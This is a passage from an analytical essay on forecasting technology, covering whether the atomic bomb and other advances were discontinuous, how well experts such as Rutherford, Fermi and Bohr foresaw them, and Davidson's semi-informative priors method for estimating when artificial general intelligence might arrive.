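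His list also includes jumps that are hard to measure, such as printing. AI Impacts found the data on book prices too uncertain to be confident that printing was a discontinuity. A strict test will miss some real jumps because good records are missing, so the true rate could be higher than 10 per cent.

### Four patterns in major advances

Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts investigation, also looked at what usually happens around a major advance. The first pattern he describes is that early versions are nearly always poor. The first laser, for example, did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. He attributes this to inventors finding it easier to make something work at all if they ignore practical requirements. The atomic bomb was an exception partly because its material was too scarce to use up on a demonstration.

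The second pattern is rapid improvement after the first version. Sailing ships took roughly 300 years to double their average speed across the Atlantic. Steamships then doubled it in about 50 years, and aircraft doubled it twice in less than 40. Computer hardware is a counterexample, since its progress stayed smooth through major changes in the underlying technology.

Third, less famous advances usually come shortly before the famous one. Explosive-driven flashes produced very intense light in the early 1940s, well before the laser of 1960. Even the atomic bomb came a few years after a notable improvement in conventional explosives. Korzekwa finds this pattern less striking, and concedes that it might only reflect the general acceleration of technology between 1700 and 2000. If progress was speeding up everywhere, every advance would have come just after a period of unusually fast progress.

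The fourth pattern is that experts disagree about what will work until something does. Manhattan Project scientists' estimates of the first bomb's power varied widely, and some expected it to fail completely. Few of the researchers competing to build the first laser expected the winning design to work. Korzekwa thinks these communities mostly agreed on what the problem was and knew what they did not understand. Disagreement among experts is therefore weak evidence that a technology is far away.

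Korzekwa looked for some counterexamples but did not seriously try to test the patterns statistically, so he seems right to give even odds that at least one of them is mostly wrong. The first pattern is probably the most useful to a forecaster, although the atomic bomb shows that the warning from a poor first version can be missing in the kind of case that matters most.

### Is the exercise worth anything?

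Critics object that anyone can make a technology's progress look smooth or abrupt by choosing the measure afterwards. The atomic bomb was a leap in explosive power per kilogram, but perhaps not per dollar. With enough measures and a flexible time window, someone can always find a smooth curve, so the claim that progress is continuous rules nothing out. The critics add that gradual progress can still seem sudden to people who haven't followed it, as European ships did to the Aztecs.

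This is a good objection to claims that technology always progresses smoothly, which AI Impacts does not make. It excluded measures contrived to show a jump, and it reported both results for the bomb. Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by naming in advance a measure that affects people's decisions. Still, because researchers can choose what to measure, the percentages have no precise meaning without a list of the measures used.

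Another problem, which the researchers admit, is that the selection of cases is biased. Sempere's sample reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because Wikipedia's editors are also more likely to include technologies that made a dramatic difference.

Other critics think the whole approach is misguided, and that physics is a better guide than history. They are clearly right about the size of the nuclear bomb's leap. Measurements of atomic masses showed how much energy nuclei contain, and so how powerful a nuclear explosive might be, which a thousand years of data on gunpowder and TNT could never have revealed.

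Physics is much less helpful for predicting how good the first version of a technology will be and when it will arrive. The laser's physical advantage over older lamps was enormous, yet the first laser was weak. Jet engines can drive a car much faster than piston engines, but Grace notes that the first jet cars to take the speed record beat the previous record only narrowly. No one learned from the measurements of atomic masses that uranium could split.

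The physical approach also requires a known quantity to compare, such as the energy in a kilogram of fuel. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and she warns against treating the bomb as evidence that AI is especially likely to leap ahead of its trend. Without such a quantity, forecasters have to rely more on trends and base rates, even though these would have completely failed to predict the bomb in 1938.

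## Did experts foresee when these technologies would arrive?

Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from trends in explosives, but one might have expected nuclear physicists to foresee it. Writers on AI often repeat four remarks that suggest they did not, or that inventors are no better at foresight, but all four are less clear-cut than the usual versions. The remarks are Ernest Rutherford's on atomic power, Enrico Fermi's on chain reactions, Niels Bohr's on the scale of a bomb project, and Wilbur Wright's on flight.

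### Moonshine and the traffic light

Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933. *Nature* reported that he warned anyone hoping to get power from transmuting atoms that "such expectations are the merest moonshine." In the popular story, Leo Szilard read about the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning.

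The physics blog Backreaction (2011) defends the remark as reasonable in context. Rutherford was talking about reactions set off by a proton beam from a new accelerator, and the beam used far more energy than the reactions released. Another version of his words limits the claim to "the means at present at our disposal". But a note in Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) cites a 1939 biography in which Rutherford says that physicists were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. That was a real forecast, and it was wrong, as a reactor was generating electricity by 1951.

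Rutherford may not have believed what he told the public. The historian John Jenkin, whose paper Backreaction summarises, argues that Rutherford understood more than his remark suggests. If Rutherford was playing down a dangerous possibility, the remark is poor evidence of what leading experts expected, but it is still a reason to be careful with experts' public statements.

The part about the next morning is doubtful too. Wellerstein notes that the exact timing is in dispute. In recollections taped around 1960, Szilard said only that he read about the speech in the newspapers and had the idea while crossing a London street at about the time of the meeting. The idea was that an element which absorbed one neutron and released two could sustain a chain reaction.

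Wellerstein also examined the patent Szilard applied for in 1934 and concluded that it described neither a bomb nor really a reactor. In its main example, carbon and beryllium pass neutrons back and forth without multiplying them, and the scheme relies on heavy neutrons that nobody had shown to exist. Szilard picked beryllium partly because an error in the published mass of helium made beryllium look unstable. He also considered testing all 92 known elements, which would have included uranium, but he found the task boring and could not interest other physicists in it. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable for others to ignore Szilard before 1939, although Szilard's earlier thinking gave him a head start once he heard about fission.

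Szilard foresaw the nuclear chain reaction five years before anybody knew of a material that could sustain one, so he had no basis for predicting a date. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, which Szilard had read in 1932, puts a world war with atomic bombs in 1956. That was only 11 years after atomic bombs were first used, but Wells was writing fiction in 1913, and nobody had reason to trust his date over any other.

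### What Fermi meant by a remote possibility

Fermi's remark dates from 1939, after the discovery of fission. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the usual version. Szilard took his worries about a chain reaction to the physicist Isidor Rabi, who asked Fermi for his opinion. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, Fermi said he meant that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and then that by "remote" he meant 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it."

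This account mixes up the events of 1933 and 1939. In it, Fermi hears Szilard's idea when Hitler is Germany's "new chancellor", but by 1939 Hitler had been in power for six years. It also makes Fermi look less imaginative than he was, since he had thought of the chain reaction himself within about a week of the news of fission. He doubted that uranium would behave as a chain reaction required, and it isn't clear whether his 10 per cent estimate was for a working chain reaction or only for the release of spare neutrons.

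Fermi's forecast of 10 per cent did not rule the event out. One common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a perfect score is zero. Fermi would get 0.9² = 0.81, compared with 0.25 for someone who had said 50 per cent. That is a bad score, but even forecasters whose probabilities are exactly right will see one in ten of the events they give a 10 per cent chance happen. Part of Fermi's error was in how he communicated the forecast, because few people who hear "remote possibility" think of 10 per cent.

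Evidence against his doubt came quickly. On 22 April 1939, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published a measurement that, according to Ord, showed fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. If Anyone Builds It says that Fermi agreed to keep the work secret but remained sceptical almost until he oversaw the first working reactor in late 1942.

### One huge factory, and fifty years to flight

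Bohr thought in 1939 that a bomb was impractical because it would need uranium-235, which was too hard to separate. Ord quotes him as saying that it could never be done without turning the United States into "one huge factory". The physicist Edward Teller, who was at a meeting where Bohr said something similar, remembered the phrase 57 years later as turning "the whole country into a factory" (*A negative influence by Bohr and working in secret*, recorded in 1996). Teller placed the meeting at Stanford, while another account puts it in Eugene Wigner's office in Princeton, so the gist of his recollection is more reliable than the details.

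Other evidence supports the main point. According to a lecture on Bohr in The New York Review of Books, he did not expect an explosive use of fission to be close when he left the United States in 1939. In a wartime text now on the Nuclear Museum's website, Bohr wrote that it had been uncertain "whether the task would surpass human resources". The progress he found on reaching England was "a revelation" to him.

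Bohr correctly identified uranium separation as the obstacle, but he overestimated how much of the economy it would take. Separation used most of the Manhattan Project's money, and Ord reports that when Bohr saw the plants, he joked that he had been right all along. But even at its peak, the whole project used 0.4 per cent of GDP and 0.2 per cent of the workforce. If Bohr literally meant the whole economy, his estimate was 250 times too high as a share of GDP. He also could not have accounted for plutonium, which avoided the separation problem and which nobody had yet suggested using in a bomb.

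The evidence for Wilbur Wright's remark is the weakest. In 1901, two years before the brothers' first powered flight, he supposedly told Orville that flight was fifty years away. The source is Wilbur's recollection in 1908. Yudkowsky gave the figure as fifty years in a 2017 essay but as a thousand on his 2025 website. Wilbur was discouraged when he made the remark in private, and he kept working on the problem, which suggests he did not entirely believe it.

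*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the same If Anyone Builds It website, also says that in 1903, about two months before the Wrights flew, the New York Times predicted that flight would take a million years. The newspaper was making a joking comparison with the time birds needed to evolve wings. The example shows that journalists could be wrong, but not that experts were.

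### From tons to kilograms

The bomb's designers had to estimate its critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, and the cost of separating each kilogram of uranium-235. The cost of a bomb depended on the product of these two figures, so any errors in them multiplied too. If each estimate could be ten times too high or too low, a bomb could cost anywhere from a hundredth of the central estimate to a hundred times that estimate.

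The bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained 64 kilograms of uranium, of which 80 per cent, or about 51 kilograms, was uranium-235. Ord says this was more than twice the critical mass for that design, which surrounded the uranium with material that reflected neutrons back into it. The table therefore compares the early estimates with roughly 25 kilograms.

| Estimate | Uranium needed | Error |
|---|---|---|
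| Francis Perrin, Paris, May 1939 | 44 tons, or 13 tons with a reflector | About 500 times too high, with a reflector |
| Frisch and Peierls, February 1940 | "A pound or two" | About 30 to 55 times too low |
| MAUD report, July 1941 | 10 kilograms | About 2.5 times too low |

Better measurement probably doesn't fully explain why the estimate fell from tons to pounds. Ord describes Perrin's figure as an estimate for uranium-235, but he also writes that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were the first to consider fast neutrons in fairly pure uranium-235. If they were, Perrin had calculated something different, and the big step was asking a better question. Frisch and Peierls's estimate was then too low, although their memorandum suggested a bomb of 5 kilograms, which was closer to the amount needed.

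The British MAUD committee predicted that a uranium-235 bomb would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. The actual figure was about 13,000 tons, but the bomb used five times as much uranium-235, so the prediction per kilogram was good. MAUD's cost estimates were much worse. It expected a plant that could make ten bombs a year to cost $20 million, but Ord puts the American plants at $870 million or more, over 40 times as much. It estimated the running cost per bomb at $1.4 million, when the actual figure was $97 million, about 70 times as much.

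Some of this error came from the estimate of how much uranium a bomb needed. By the end of the war, the American plants were producing enough uranium-235 for a bomb every two months, or about 300 kilograms a year. The plant MAUD imagined would have made 100 kilograms a year. Per kilogram, MAUD's estimates of building and running costs were both about 14 times too low. The committee knew the physics far better than the engineering, because physicists could calculate an explosion from laboratory data but nobody had built a plant of this kind.

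The estimate of the date was more accurate than the estimate of the cost. The American review of November 1941 estimated that atomic bombs might be ready in three or four years with an all-out effort, and the United States bombed Hiroshima three years and nine months later. The project kept to its timetable partly because the government was willing to overspend, whereas a project that can't exceed its budget will tend to finish late.

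Forecasts of the atomic bomb improved greatly in about two and a half years. In early 1939, leading physicists disagreed about whether it was possible. By the end of 1941, a small group had a good idea of when it would arrive, though the public had no idea. Atomic energy had appeared in newspapers and novels for years, yet according to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), the discovery of fission still "came as a shock".

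### Will there be a warning?

In 2017, Yudkowsky argued from the nuclear and aviation stories that no event would make people agree that powerful AI was close. He compared such an event to a fire alarm. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, students filled out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky's interpretation is that people stay put because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that they can leave without embarrassment when an alarm sounds, even though smoke is better evidence of fire.

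Yudkowsky expects many signs that AI is approaching but no clear alarm, for several reasons. A technology looks much the same fifty years away as two years away to people who don't know how to build it. Its arrival date depends on what the best-informed people know, so everyone else will overestimate the difficulty. Experts also judge difficulty by their current tools. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how long it takes before one computer-science graduate can do in a week anything that the whole field of neural networks could do at the start of that period, and the most common answer was five years.

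His other evidence was a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that powerful AI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered tentatively. One predicted that systems would not reach 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. Within months a new result reached 70 per cent, which, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, did not refute the prediction. He cared more about the silence, which suggested that the panellists had not based their confidence about distant dates on any model of what would happen before then.

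In *The Precipice*, Ord used the stories about Rutherford, Fermi and Wright for a more modest purpose, to show that confident dismissals by leading authorities deserve limited trust. His footnotes mention several of the problems with these stories.

Michael Aird, a researcher who largely agrees with both men's conclusions, replied that the cases support those conclusions less clearly than the two men imply. Fermi might have been well calibrated, and Wright's remark was private. The bomb is also a special case because it was developed in wartime secrecy. Many people outside the American project expected a bomb, including scientists in Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union. Aird looked up the first and last quotations on a popular list of experts who had called flight impossible, and found a source only for the first.

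His best objection is about how the examples were chosen. Suppose that experts have made 1,000 recorded statements that some technology is impossible or far away. If they were right 99 per cent of the time, there would still be ten failures, and if they were right 1 per cent of the time, there would be 990. Anyone looking for four failures would succeed in either case, so finding four is almost no evidence of how often experts are wrong. Four statements drawn at random would be much stronger evidence. All four would be wrong 96 per cent of the time if experts were wrong 99 per cent of the time, but only once in 100 million draws if experts were wrong 1 per cent of the time.

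Aird had argued that Szilard's idea was less of a coincidence because Rutherford's speech provoked it. One reader replied that this makes technology harder to predict, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to have that effect. Another wrote that if experts say "remote" when they mean 10 per cent, they mislead listeners whether or not their private estimate is sound. Aird partly agreed, but noted that listeners can ask for a number, as Rabi did. A third reader complained that people can always find an excuse for a failed prediction afterwards, and doubted that these four predictions were more flawed than the average expert forecast.

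Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave the best answer to the concern about selection bias. He argued that if there have been only about 100 technologies as important as flight and nuclear weapons, then two cases in which nearly everybody was surprised mean that such surprises happen at least 2 per cent of the time. Aird accepted this. That rate is enough to justify some preparation, but it falls far short of showing that experts usually fail to foresee when such technologies will arrive.

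If Anyone Builds It (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) makes the narrower claim that it can be easy to predict that a technology is possible and will matter, but hard to predict exactly when it will arrive. Szilard could warn the American government in 1939, but he could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready in six years. The website also cites AI forecasts whose predicted dates moved more than a decade closer between 2021 and 2023. Expert forecasters it cites gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so that July.

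This version fits the nuclear history better, with one exception. Predicting when the bomb would arrive was impossible in 1939, but the November 1941 review got the date about right almost four years ahead. Yudkowsky's essay says confident predictions of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two in advance. The review still supports his other point, because its estimate was secret and an outsider could not have used it.

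### Forecasts that came too early

People expected too little in all the famous remarks, but too much in collections of ambitious forecasts. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two American futurists, published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the year 2000. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes how Richard Albright later had eight experts rate the forecasts, and they judged about 45 per cent to be accurate. The best included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, while the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

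Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list. The natural interpretation is that they expected five to ten failures, but there were about 55. Muehlhauser also considers a more lenient interpretation, in which they gave each innovation perhaps a 65 to 90 per cent chance, but even then they should have expected no more than 35 failures. He prefers the first interpretation because a second list in the same book gave "less likely" innovations chances of up to about 83 per cent, so the chances on the main list must have been higher. The ratings are rough, since many of the forecasts were vague and the judges often disagreed.

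*Timing Technology*, an essay on technology start-ups, argues that forecasters are often right about what will happen and wrong about when. A videophone appeared at the New York World's Fair in 1964, and people long cited it as an invention that nobody wanted. By 2012, people were making video calls on smartphones. People foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and screens were good enough for it. One investor expected smartphones to take off in 2004 and was repeatedly disappointed before they suddenly did.

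The essay attributes the difficulty of predicting timing to bottlenecks. A product may need several components to be good enough at once, and it is easier to imagine the product than to know when the last component will be ready. Similarly, in 1933 Szilard had the principle of a chain reaction but knew of no element that would sustain one. The essay has a selection problem of its own, because most of its examples eventually succeeded, and including ideas that never worked would make forecasters look worse.

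Neither kind of collection can show whether experts tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic, because predictions that something would not happen can only be wrong if it does, and predictions that it would happen by 2000 can only be wrong if it comes late or never. Together, the collections are a better reason to widen the range of dates in both directions than to move the whole forecast earlier. A fairer test would compare every forecast that a group of experts made, including the probabilities they gave, with what other informed people expected at the time. Muehlhauser had no such comparison for the 1967 list, so its 55 failures cannot show whether Kahn and Wiener were worse forecasters than their contemporaries.

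## How can past technologies be turned into odds for the arrival of powerful AI?

Past forecasts are a good reason to allow for a wide range of dates for powerful AI, but they do not show how likely each date is. To estimate those probabilities, a forecaster can treat each past year of AI research as a failed attempt and use the history of other technologies to judge how often such attempts succeed. Davidson (2021) developed this method in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

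Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College founded AI as a field. Each year this person hears how much effort went into AI research and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson's estimates are what such a person could reasonably believe in 2021. They are a starting point, or prior, which other evidence should raise or lower.

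### Laplace's rule and its fault

The method starts from a puzzle posed by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given that someone has seen it rise N days in a row and knows nothing else about the universe. Laplace assumed a fixed but unknown chance each day, treated every value of that chance as equally likely beforehand, and got (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2). The same reasoning applies to AI if each year without AGI counts as a failure. By 2020 there had been 64 such years, so the chance of success in the next year would be 1 in 66, and the chance by the end of 2036 would be about 20 per cent.

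Davidson thinks this is far too high, because Laplace's rule gives any project a 50 per cent chance of success in its first year. Applied in 1956, it would have given AGI a 91 per cent chance within ten years. Years of failure lower the estimate, but they do not fully correct for the high starting point. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. If an attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure becomes 99 per cent, and if it lasts two years, 83 per cent.

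### The rule with a lower starting point

His remedy is to choose the first-trial probability, the chance of success on the first attempt, instead of accepting one half. Call it 1/m. The true chance per trial, p, is still fixed and unknown, but small values are now more likely than large ones. In the simplest version the probability density of p is (m − 1)(1 − p)^(m − 2), which has an average of 1/m and gives Laplace's rule when m is 2. Averaging over all values of p, the chance that the first n trials all fail is:

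(m − 1) ÷ (m + n − 1)

Dividing the chance of n + 1 failures by the chance of n failures gives the chance that the next trial fails after n failures, which is (m + n − 1) ÷ (m + n). The next trial therefore succeeds with probability:

1 ÷ (m + n)

It is as if the forecaster had seen m imaginary trials with one success among them, and then n real failures.

To look further ahead, multiply the chances that each of the next k trials fails:

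(m + n − 1)/(m + n) × (m + n)/(m + n + 1) × … × (m + n + k − 2)/(m + n + k − 1)

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

k ÷ (m + n + k − 1)

Davidson's preferred first-trial probability is 1/300. After 70 years of failure from 1956 to 2026, that gives a chance of AGI in the next ten years of 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6 per cent.

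The 70 failures matter less than one might expect, since the same formula gives 3.2 per cent for ten years without them. Someone who starts at 1 in 300 already expects a long wait, so 70 years of failure are no great surprise. The failures matter much more when the starting probability is higher. A first-trial probability of 1 in 20 implies a 34 per cent chance in the first ten years, but only 10 per cent in the ten years after 70 failures. A very low estimate for the coming decade therefore has to come mostly from a belief that AGI was always going to be hard, because the record of failure is not enough to support it.

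The full version has one more setting, the number of virtual successes (v), which controls how quickly failures change the estimate. If the first trial has a 1 in m chance of success, the chance for the next trial after n failures is 1 ÷ (m + n/v). Starting from 1 in 100, fifty failures lower the chance to 1 in 150 when v is 1, to 1 in 600 when v is 0.1, and to 1 in 105 when v is 10. Davidson chose v by asking which changes seemed reasonable. He finds the drop to 1 in 600 too large and the drop to 1 in 105 too small, and prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1. Within that range, the choice makes little difference to the estimate when the first-trial probability is low.

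### Which past technologies count

The first-trial probability has the most influence on the result and the weakest evidence behind it. Davidson estimated it from four reference classes, and he describes the argument from each as fairly weak.

| Reference class | What it suggests for the first year | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
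| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The second class is a check on the method. If scientists are pursuing ten such technologies at once and the method gives each a high probability, it will predict more revolutions per decade than anyone expects. The figure for conjectures is based on the best data, which comes from AI Impacts, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

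For the first class, he lists 11 achievements with a median completion time of 75 years. The list includes only fields that succeeded, so it has the survivorship bias that affects most histories of technology. The size of the correction depends on how many fields failed, which nobody has counted. Without a correction, a median of 75 years implies a first-trial probability of 1/76 and a 6.5 per cent chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026. If, as is plausible, there was a comparable field that never reached its goal for every field on the list, only a quarter of the fields would have succeeded within 75 years. That implies a first-trial probability of about 1/226 and a ten-year chance of 3.3 per cent, about half the uncorrected figure.

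Davidson chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. Counting from 2020, this puts the chance of AGI by 2036 between 1.5 and 9 per cent, and his central value gives 4 per cent. His reviewers suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and the time between first imagining a technology and building it, which for flight ran from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. He did not work out what these classes imply, but most would surely lower the estimate. There is no rule for deciding which class AGI belongs to, so a forecaster who already has a date in mind can probably find a class that supports it.

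### When the count begins

The formula also needs a start date, so the difference between having an idea and making a major commitment matters again. If the atomic bomb is the model, and projects like it have an even chance of success within seven years, the first-trial probability is 1/8. Counting from 1956, the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026 is then only 11 per cent, because there have been so many years of failure. If serious effort of that kind began only ten years ago, the same model gives a chance of 37 per cent.

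Davidson mostly starts counting from 1956. His main alternative is 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to one estimate of the human brain's. Moving the start to 2000 raises the chance of powerful AI by 2036 from 9 to 12 per cent if the first-trial probability is 1/100, but hardly changes it if that probability is 1/300.

One could also argue that people have been trying to automate their work since civilisation began. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally lowers the chance to about 0.2 per cent, but it gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year in the twentieth century. When he weights years by a rough measure of technological progress, the whole period before 1956 adds only 139 trials, and his central estimate falls from 4.2 to 3.1 per cent.

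### Counting researchers and computing power

Calendar years have the same fault on a smaller scale, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tries a second definition, in which a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. He uses percentages because he is unsure even roughly how much effort AGI requires, and because research tends to get harder as a field advances. A standard economic model describes this as:

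progress per year = constant × number of researchers × (level of technology)^φ

When φ is below 1, the level of technology is proportional to total researcher-years raised to the power 1 ÷ (1 − φ). If φ is 0.5, for example, each 1 per cent increase in researcher-years raises the level of technology by about 2 per cent, however advanced the field already is. He then assumes that each 1 per cent increase in the level of technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

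His first-trial probability assumes a field growing at an ordinary rate, which he sets at 4.3 per cent a year, the long-run growth in American research. He took AI research to be growing at about 11 per cent a year, so each calendar year counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. In the formula, 70 past failures become 175 and ten future trials become 25. The chance for the next ten years is then 25 ÷ 499, or 5 per cent, nearly twice the figure for calendar years. Faster growth adds past failures as well as future trials, but the failures matter less when the first-trial probability is low.

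The third definition counts each 1 per cent increase in the computing power, or compute, used to develop the largest AI system so far. To compare compute with research, Davidson used OpenAI's finding that, over seven years, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period, so he treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute.

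Compute was growing so quickly that this still produced many trials. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost about $4.6 million to train. He assumed that compute would become 100 times cheaper by 2036 and that the most expensive training run would then cost between $100 million and $100 billion. These assumptions gave 7 per cent at the low end of spending and 13 per cent at the high end. He then added admittedly speculative comparisons with the computation done by human brains and by evolution, which raised his central figure to 15 per cent.

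| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall estimate, Davidson set the weights by intuition, giving 30 per cent to each of the three definitions and 10 per cent to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted them because AGI had not arrived by 2020, shifting weight from versions that had confidently expected it by then to more sceptical ones. This gave an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 per cent chance by 2100. His low and high cases ran from 1 to 18 per cent for 2036, and from 5 to 35 per cent for 2100.

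### What has overtaken the results

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. AGI had not arrived by 2025, and Davidson had calculated that in that case his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 per cent.

Other events point the opposite way. The low end of his spending range for 2036 was $100 million for a single training run, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. One of the speculative comparisons gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run used about 10^24 operations, as much computation as a human brain does in 30 years. Google's language model PaLM passed that level in 2022 and was nothing like AGI. This is evidence against the comparison, but it also shows how quickly compute was growing.

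A bigger problem is that the method ignores progress in AI. The calendar-year version counts the two years from 2021 to 2023, when some AI forecasts moved more than a decade closer, as two more failures to develop AGI, and so slightly lowers the odds of AGI. Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about AI's abilities. In 2021, he thought including it would lower the odds for the next few years, because AI systems were nowhere near matching people at running a company or conducting scientific research. That argument is much weaker now that AI systems carry out parts of scientific research themselves.

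### One breakthrough, six steps or two routes

The simple formula treats AGI as something that could arrive in any year with a single success. The histories of the hydrogen bomb and the missile show that this assumption matters a great deal. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how the odds change if more than one success is needed. It assumes a constant hazard rate for each step, meaning that an unfinished step is equally likely to be finished in any short period, however long people have worked on it.

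| What stands in the way | Average wait | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough | 30 years | 15% | 28% | 63% |
| Six successive steps of five years each | 30 years | 0.06% | 1.7% | 55% |
| The same six steps with four completed | 10 years | 26% | 59% | 98% |
| Either of two independent breakthroughs | 15 years | 28% | 49% | 86% |

For one breakthrough, the chance of success within t years is 1 − e^(−t/30), which is 15 per cent for five years. With six steps, a five-year period completes one step on average, and success requires six. The chance of at least six is:

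1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + 1/120) = 0.06%

If four steps are already complete, only two remain, and the chance of completing them is 1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1), or 26 per cent. If the project has two independent routes, each with an 85 per cent chance of failing within five years, the chance that at least one succeeds in that time is 1 − 0.85², or 28 per cent.

The average wait is 30 years in both the one-breakthrough and six-step cases, but success within five years is more than 250 times as likely in the one-breakthrough case. A forecast that gives only an average date therefore omits most of what matters to someone worried about early arrival.

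Progress is also much more informative when a technology requires several steps. If it requires only one breakthrough, a forecaster learns nothing about the date from watching the work, and the chance of success in the next five years is still 15 per cent after ten years of failure. With six steps, seeing four of them completed raises the five-year chance from 0.06 per cent to 26 per cent.

This advantage depends on knowing which steps remain. Suppose a forecaster is sure that six steps are needed in total but thinks any number from one to six is equally likely to remain. The chance of powerful AI within five years is then 17 per cent, close to the figure for one breakthrough. Some steps may also be unforeseen, as implosion was in the Manhattan Project. If two steps appear to remain but there is an unnoticed third, the chance within five years falls from 26 per cent to 8 per cent.

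Parallel routes raise the odds only to the extent that they are independent, as with the wartime methods of making bomb material. If the same obstacle could block both routes in the example, the chance that at least one succeeds is closer to 15 per cent than to 28.

### How Davidson handles several steps

Davidson considered that AGI might require several separate achievements. In one extension of his model, each achievement has its own first-trial probability and its own count of failures, and AGI arrives when all are complete. He adjusts these probabilities so that the chance of AGI in the first century of effort stays at about 25 per cent. With two achievements, each needs a first-trial probability of 1/100, which gives each an even chance of being completed within the century and both a one-in-four chance.

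Surprisingly, requiring more achievements raises his estimate for 2036, from 4.2 per cent with one to 5.4 per cent with two and 6.9 per cent with a hundred. If AGI needs several achievements, it was very unlikely to arrive in the 1960s, so more of the fixed 25 per cent has to fall in later decades. He also simulated a version in which the achievements come one after another. After about 50 years, its yearly chance of success was within a factor of two of the simple model's.

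His versions give similar forecasts because in all of them the forecaster knows that AGI is unfinished but not how many steps are complete, so there may be only one left. Under his formula for two achievements, if both were known to be unfinished in 2020, each would have an 8.9 per cent chance of completion by 2036, and the chance of completing both would be only 0.8 per cent. If one were known to be finished, the chance would be 8.9 per cent. His 5.4 per cent is an average of these cases for someone who cannot tell which is true. He is right that adding steps barely changes that person's forecast, but his figure is unsuitable for anyone who can name an unfinished step.

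The result also depends on whether the difficulties are related. In an appendix, Davidson supposes that attempts at each of several achievements are known to have failed for 64 years, and he gives each achievement the optimistic first-trial probability of one half. If one achievement remains, it has a 20 per cent chance of being completed by 2036. If three independent ones remain, the chance of completing them all by then is 0.8 per cent, even if 997 others have already been completed, because those successes don't change the model's estimates for the last three. If a single advance would solve all three, the chance returns to 20 per cent. Real steps in AI probably fall in between, since they draw on the same researchers and computers and a general method may solve several problems at once.

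He did not model alternative routes, which would raise the estimate, or uncertainty about the number of steps, though he suggested both as future work. His claim that other reasonable models would change the result by less than a factor of two therefore covers only a few kinds of model, as he partly acknowledges.

### Is the answer worth having?

One reader's comment on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer from the research organisation Epoch AI, calls the method "useless". The reader sees no clear-cut event that could count as a first trial of building AGI, and no sensible way to give it a probability. The assumption can be restated without trials, since a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to a 25 per cent chance of success in the first century of effort. But the reader's doubt about the probability is still reasonable, because nobody has a good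 sample of centuries-long research efforts against which to check the 25 per cent.

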